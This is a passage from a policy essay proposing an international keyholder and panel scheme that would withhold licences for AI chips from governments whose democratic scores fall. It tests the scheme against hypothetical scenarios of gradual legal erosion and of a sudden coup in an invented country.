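Only people who have examined the events should be able to order a full refusal. Under a full refusal, keyholders sign nothing for the police, intelligence services or armed forces, except for defence against foreign attack. The agreement could give the power to order one to a panel of five. The government and the largest opposition party would each choose one member at the start, and courts or bar associations abroad would choose the other three. Four members would have to agree and publish their reasons.

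When a score crosses the line, the panel has 90 days to hear the government and decide whether to refuse, keep requiring six approvals or return to five. The government can dispute the assessor's score, but the panel can't question V-Dem's anonymous experts, so it has to establish for itself what happened to the courts or the media. Opposition parties, judges and civil groups may send evidence. A hospital or other public body that loses access by mistake can ask for it back and must get an answer within a day. The government may appeal once to arbitrators in another country, who have 60 days to decide. The panel's decision stays in force during the appeal.

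To regain access, the government must show that it has reversed the acts the panel named, and the panel must reply within 30 days. Waiting for the score to recover would punish a new government for its predecessor's conduct, as a rule tied to an index would have done in Hungary in 2026. But restoring full access at once could help a government that reformed only on paper, so the six-approval level should stay in place for another year.

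The rule also needs a default for when the panel doesn't decide. In the EU, inaction first let Hungary keep receiving money and later kept its funds frozen. Here, a missed deadline could leave the six-approval level in place. A government would then gain little by blocking the panel, and the panel could not cut off a legitimate government by failing to act.

An annual score comes out too late to halt approvals during a coup, so the agreement should list events that anyone can observe. Examples are soldiers or police keeping members out of parliament, the government detaining a top judge over a ruling, and officials detaining a keyholder or demanding a key. Any two keyholders from different countries could certify such an event and halt approvals for 72 hours while the panel checks the claim. A keyholder who certifies an event that did not happen would lose their key.

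### Five years of legal erosion, 2027 to 2031

Suppose Ostavia has just signed, and its 2026 scores are its highest in ten years. On 1 July 2027 its parliament lowers the judges' retirement age. In 2028 the governing party fills the vacancies and sets up a media regulator that it controls. Businesses friendly to the party then buy newspapers, and in May 2031 the government holds an election under rules that favour it. The table uses V-Dem's formula and invented scores for the courts and free expression. Election ratings fall from 0.70 to 0.55 in 2031, and everything else stays the same.

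| Year described | Published | Courts | Free expression | Liberal Democracy Index | Effect under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | March 2027 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.454 | Five approvals |
| 2027 | March 2028 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.441 | Five approvals |
| 2028 | March 2029 | **0.50** | 0.70 | 0.408 | **Six approvals, panel review** |
| 2029 | March 2030 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.370 | Six approvals |
| 2030 | March 2031 | 0.40 | 0.52 | **0.347** | Six approvals |
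| 2031 | March 2032 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.314 | Six approvals |

The court index triggers the rule in March 2029, 20 months after the retirement law. The Liberal Democracy Index alone would have triggered it in March 2031, two months before the election. If the experts had rated the courts at 0.53 for 2028 instead of 0.50, the court index would have triggered the rule a year later, in March 2030.

The panel examines the new judges' appointments and in June 2029 keeps the requirement at six approvals, because elections are still competitive. That September the interior ministry asks to match phone locations against a list of "public order risks". The three keyholders at home sign, as do two abroad who accept the description. The other two refuse because they have heard from a ministry employee that the list consists of protest organisers. Five signatures would have been enough in February, but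 the request now needs six.

The index helps here because the government needs years to change the courts and wants the surveillance system only near the end. The rule does nothing about the retirement law. A government that expects to be refused can also use those first 20 months to look for compute elsewhere.

### An emergency order in February 2028

Now suppose instead that Ostavia's institutions are healthy. On 9 February 2028 its president, facing impeachment, declares an emergency.

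| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9 February, 21:00 | Soldiers stop members from entering parliament |
| 22:00 | The interior ministry asks for a camera search to find members in hiding, and wants approval by 02:00 |
| 22:30 | Keyholders in two countries watch the live broadcast and certify a listed event, which halts approvals |
| 10 February, 10:30 | The last licences for systems that were already running expire |
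| 12 February, 22:30 | The panel's deadline |
| March 2029 | V-Dem publishes its scores for 2028 |

On that night, the latest V-Dem scores cover 2026 and are excellent. The next release, due in a few weeks, covers 2027, so the emergency will not affect the published scores for another 13 months. A rule that relied only on the index would leave the ordinary five-approval requirement in force.

The event clause stops the new request in time, but it works too slowly against systems that are already running. The timetable assumes that software renews its licence every 12 hours, which matches the two licences a day in one of Petrie's calculations. South Korea's martial law in 2024 lasted only about six hours, so a search system that the keyholders had approved for ordinary crime could have been used to hunt legislators throughout such an emergency. The draft should give systems that track people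 one-hour licences, although an hour's network failure would then stop legitimate police searches too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days to avoid such interruptions, and these would suit hospitals better.

Suppose instead that the emergency is real. Bombs go off in the capital that night, parliament stays open, and the police ask to search camera footage for the attackers. None of the listed events has occurred, so the request needs five approvals. If each keyholder has only an 80 percent chance of answering at that hour, the police have an 85 percent chance of getting them. If the request needed six approvals, the chance would be 58 percent, which is too low for a government that may be innocent. Giving each keyholder a deputy who is just as likely to answer would raise the chance of getting six approvals to 97 percent.

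### Foreign scorers, published lines and stolen keys

Todd Blanche, the acting US attorney general, said of the Anthropic dispute that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. V-Dem has an even weaker claim to authority over an elected government, because voters in Ostavia did not choose V-Dem's experts, don't know their names and can't remove them.

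Democracies sometimes accept foreign judgement. Forty-six European countries have agreed to obey the European Court of Human Rights. But that court hears the government and explains its ruling, while V-Dem does neither. The objection therefore defeats a rule under which a score by itself shuts down a government's systems. It is weaker against a rule that Ostavia's own parliament adopted, where a score only raises the number of required signatures by one and a panel must give reasons for anything more. Ostavia should also be able to leave, with the exit taking effect only after the next general election, so that voters have a say and a government can't leave as soon as it needs the compute.

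Another difficulty is that governments must consent to the rule, and one that expects a bad score won't sign. The United States would have been at the six-approval level since V-Dem's March 2026 release, and it is hard to imagine the present administration agreeing to that. The rule would mostly bind countries that had joined under an earlier government that was less worried about its own score.

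A government can also use a published limit to work out how far it can go. Ostavia's rulers could lower both the court index and the free expression index by 0.19, just short of the limit for each. The Liberal Democracy Index would fall from 0.454 to 0.373, a drop of 0.08, which is also within its limit. If they did the same to elections and the legislature, the Liberal Democracy Index would fall by about 0.15 and trigger the rule. Together, the limits reduce the possible damage but still allow a serious attack on the courts and the press. The remedy is to let four panel members open a review without waiting for a score. This gives the panel more discretion and makes the choice of its members more important, and a government will say that the panel has changed the rules after the fact. Even so, it is better than a rule that guarantees safety to any government that stops at 0.19.

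A government could also take the keys before its score falls. Petrie's chips have a built-in public key for checking signatures, so nobody can make them reject licences signed with a stolen signing key. The keyholders should therefore never assemble the full signing key in one place. Established cryptographic methods let them sign jointly using separate shares of the key. They can also replace the shares periodically, which makes an old stolen share useless. If police seize a domestic keyholder, the others can treat that as one of the rule's listed events.

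These precautions apply only to chips with locks. The 350 chips that could transcribe all of Ostavia's phone calls would fit in 44 servers with eight chips each. The agreement can require the security services to declare the chips they already own and to admit inspectors, but an interior ministry that bought 44 servers before the agreement was signed could probably hide them.
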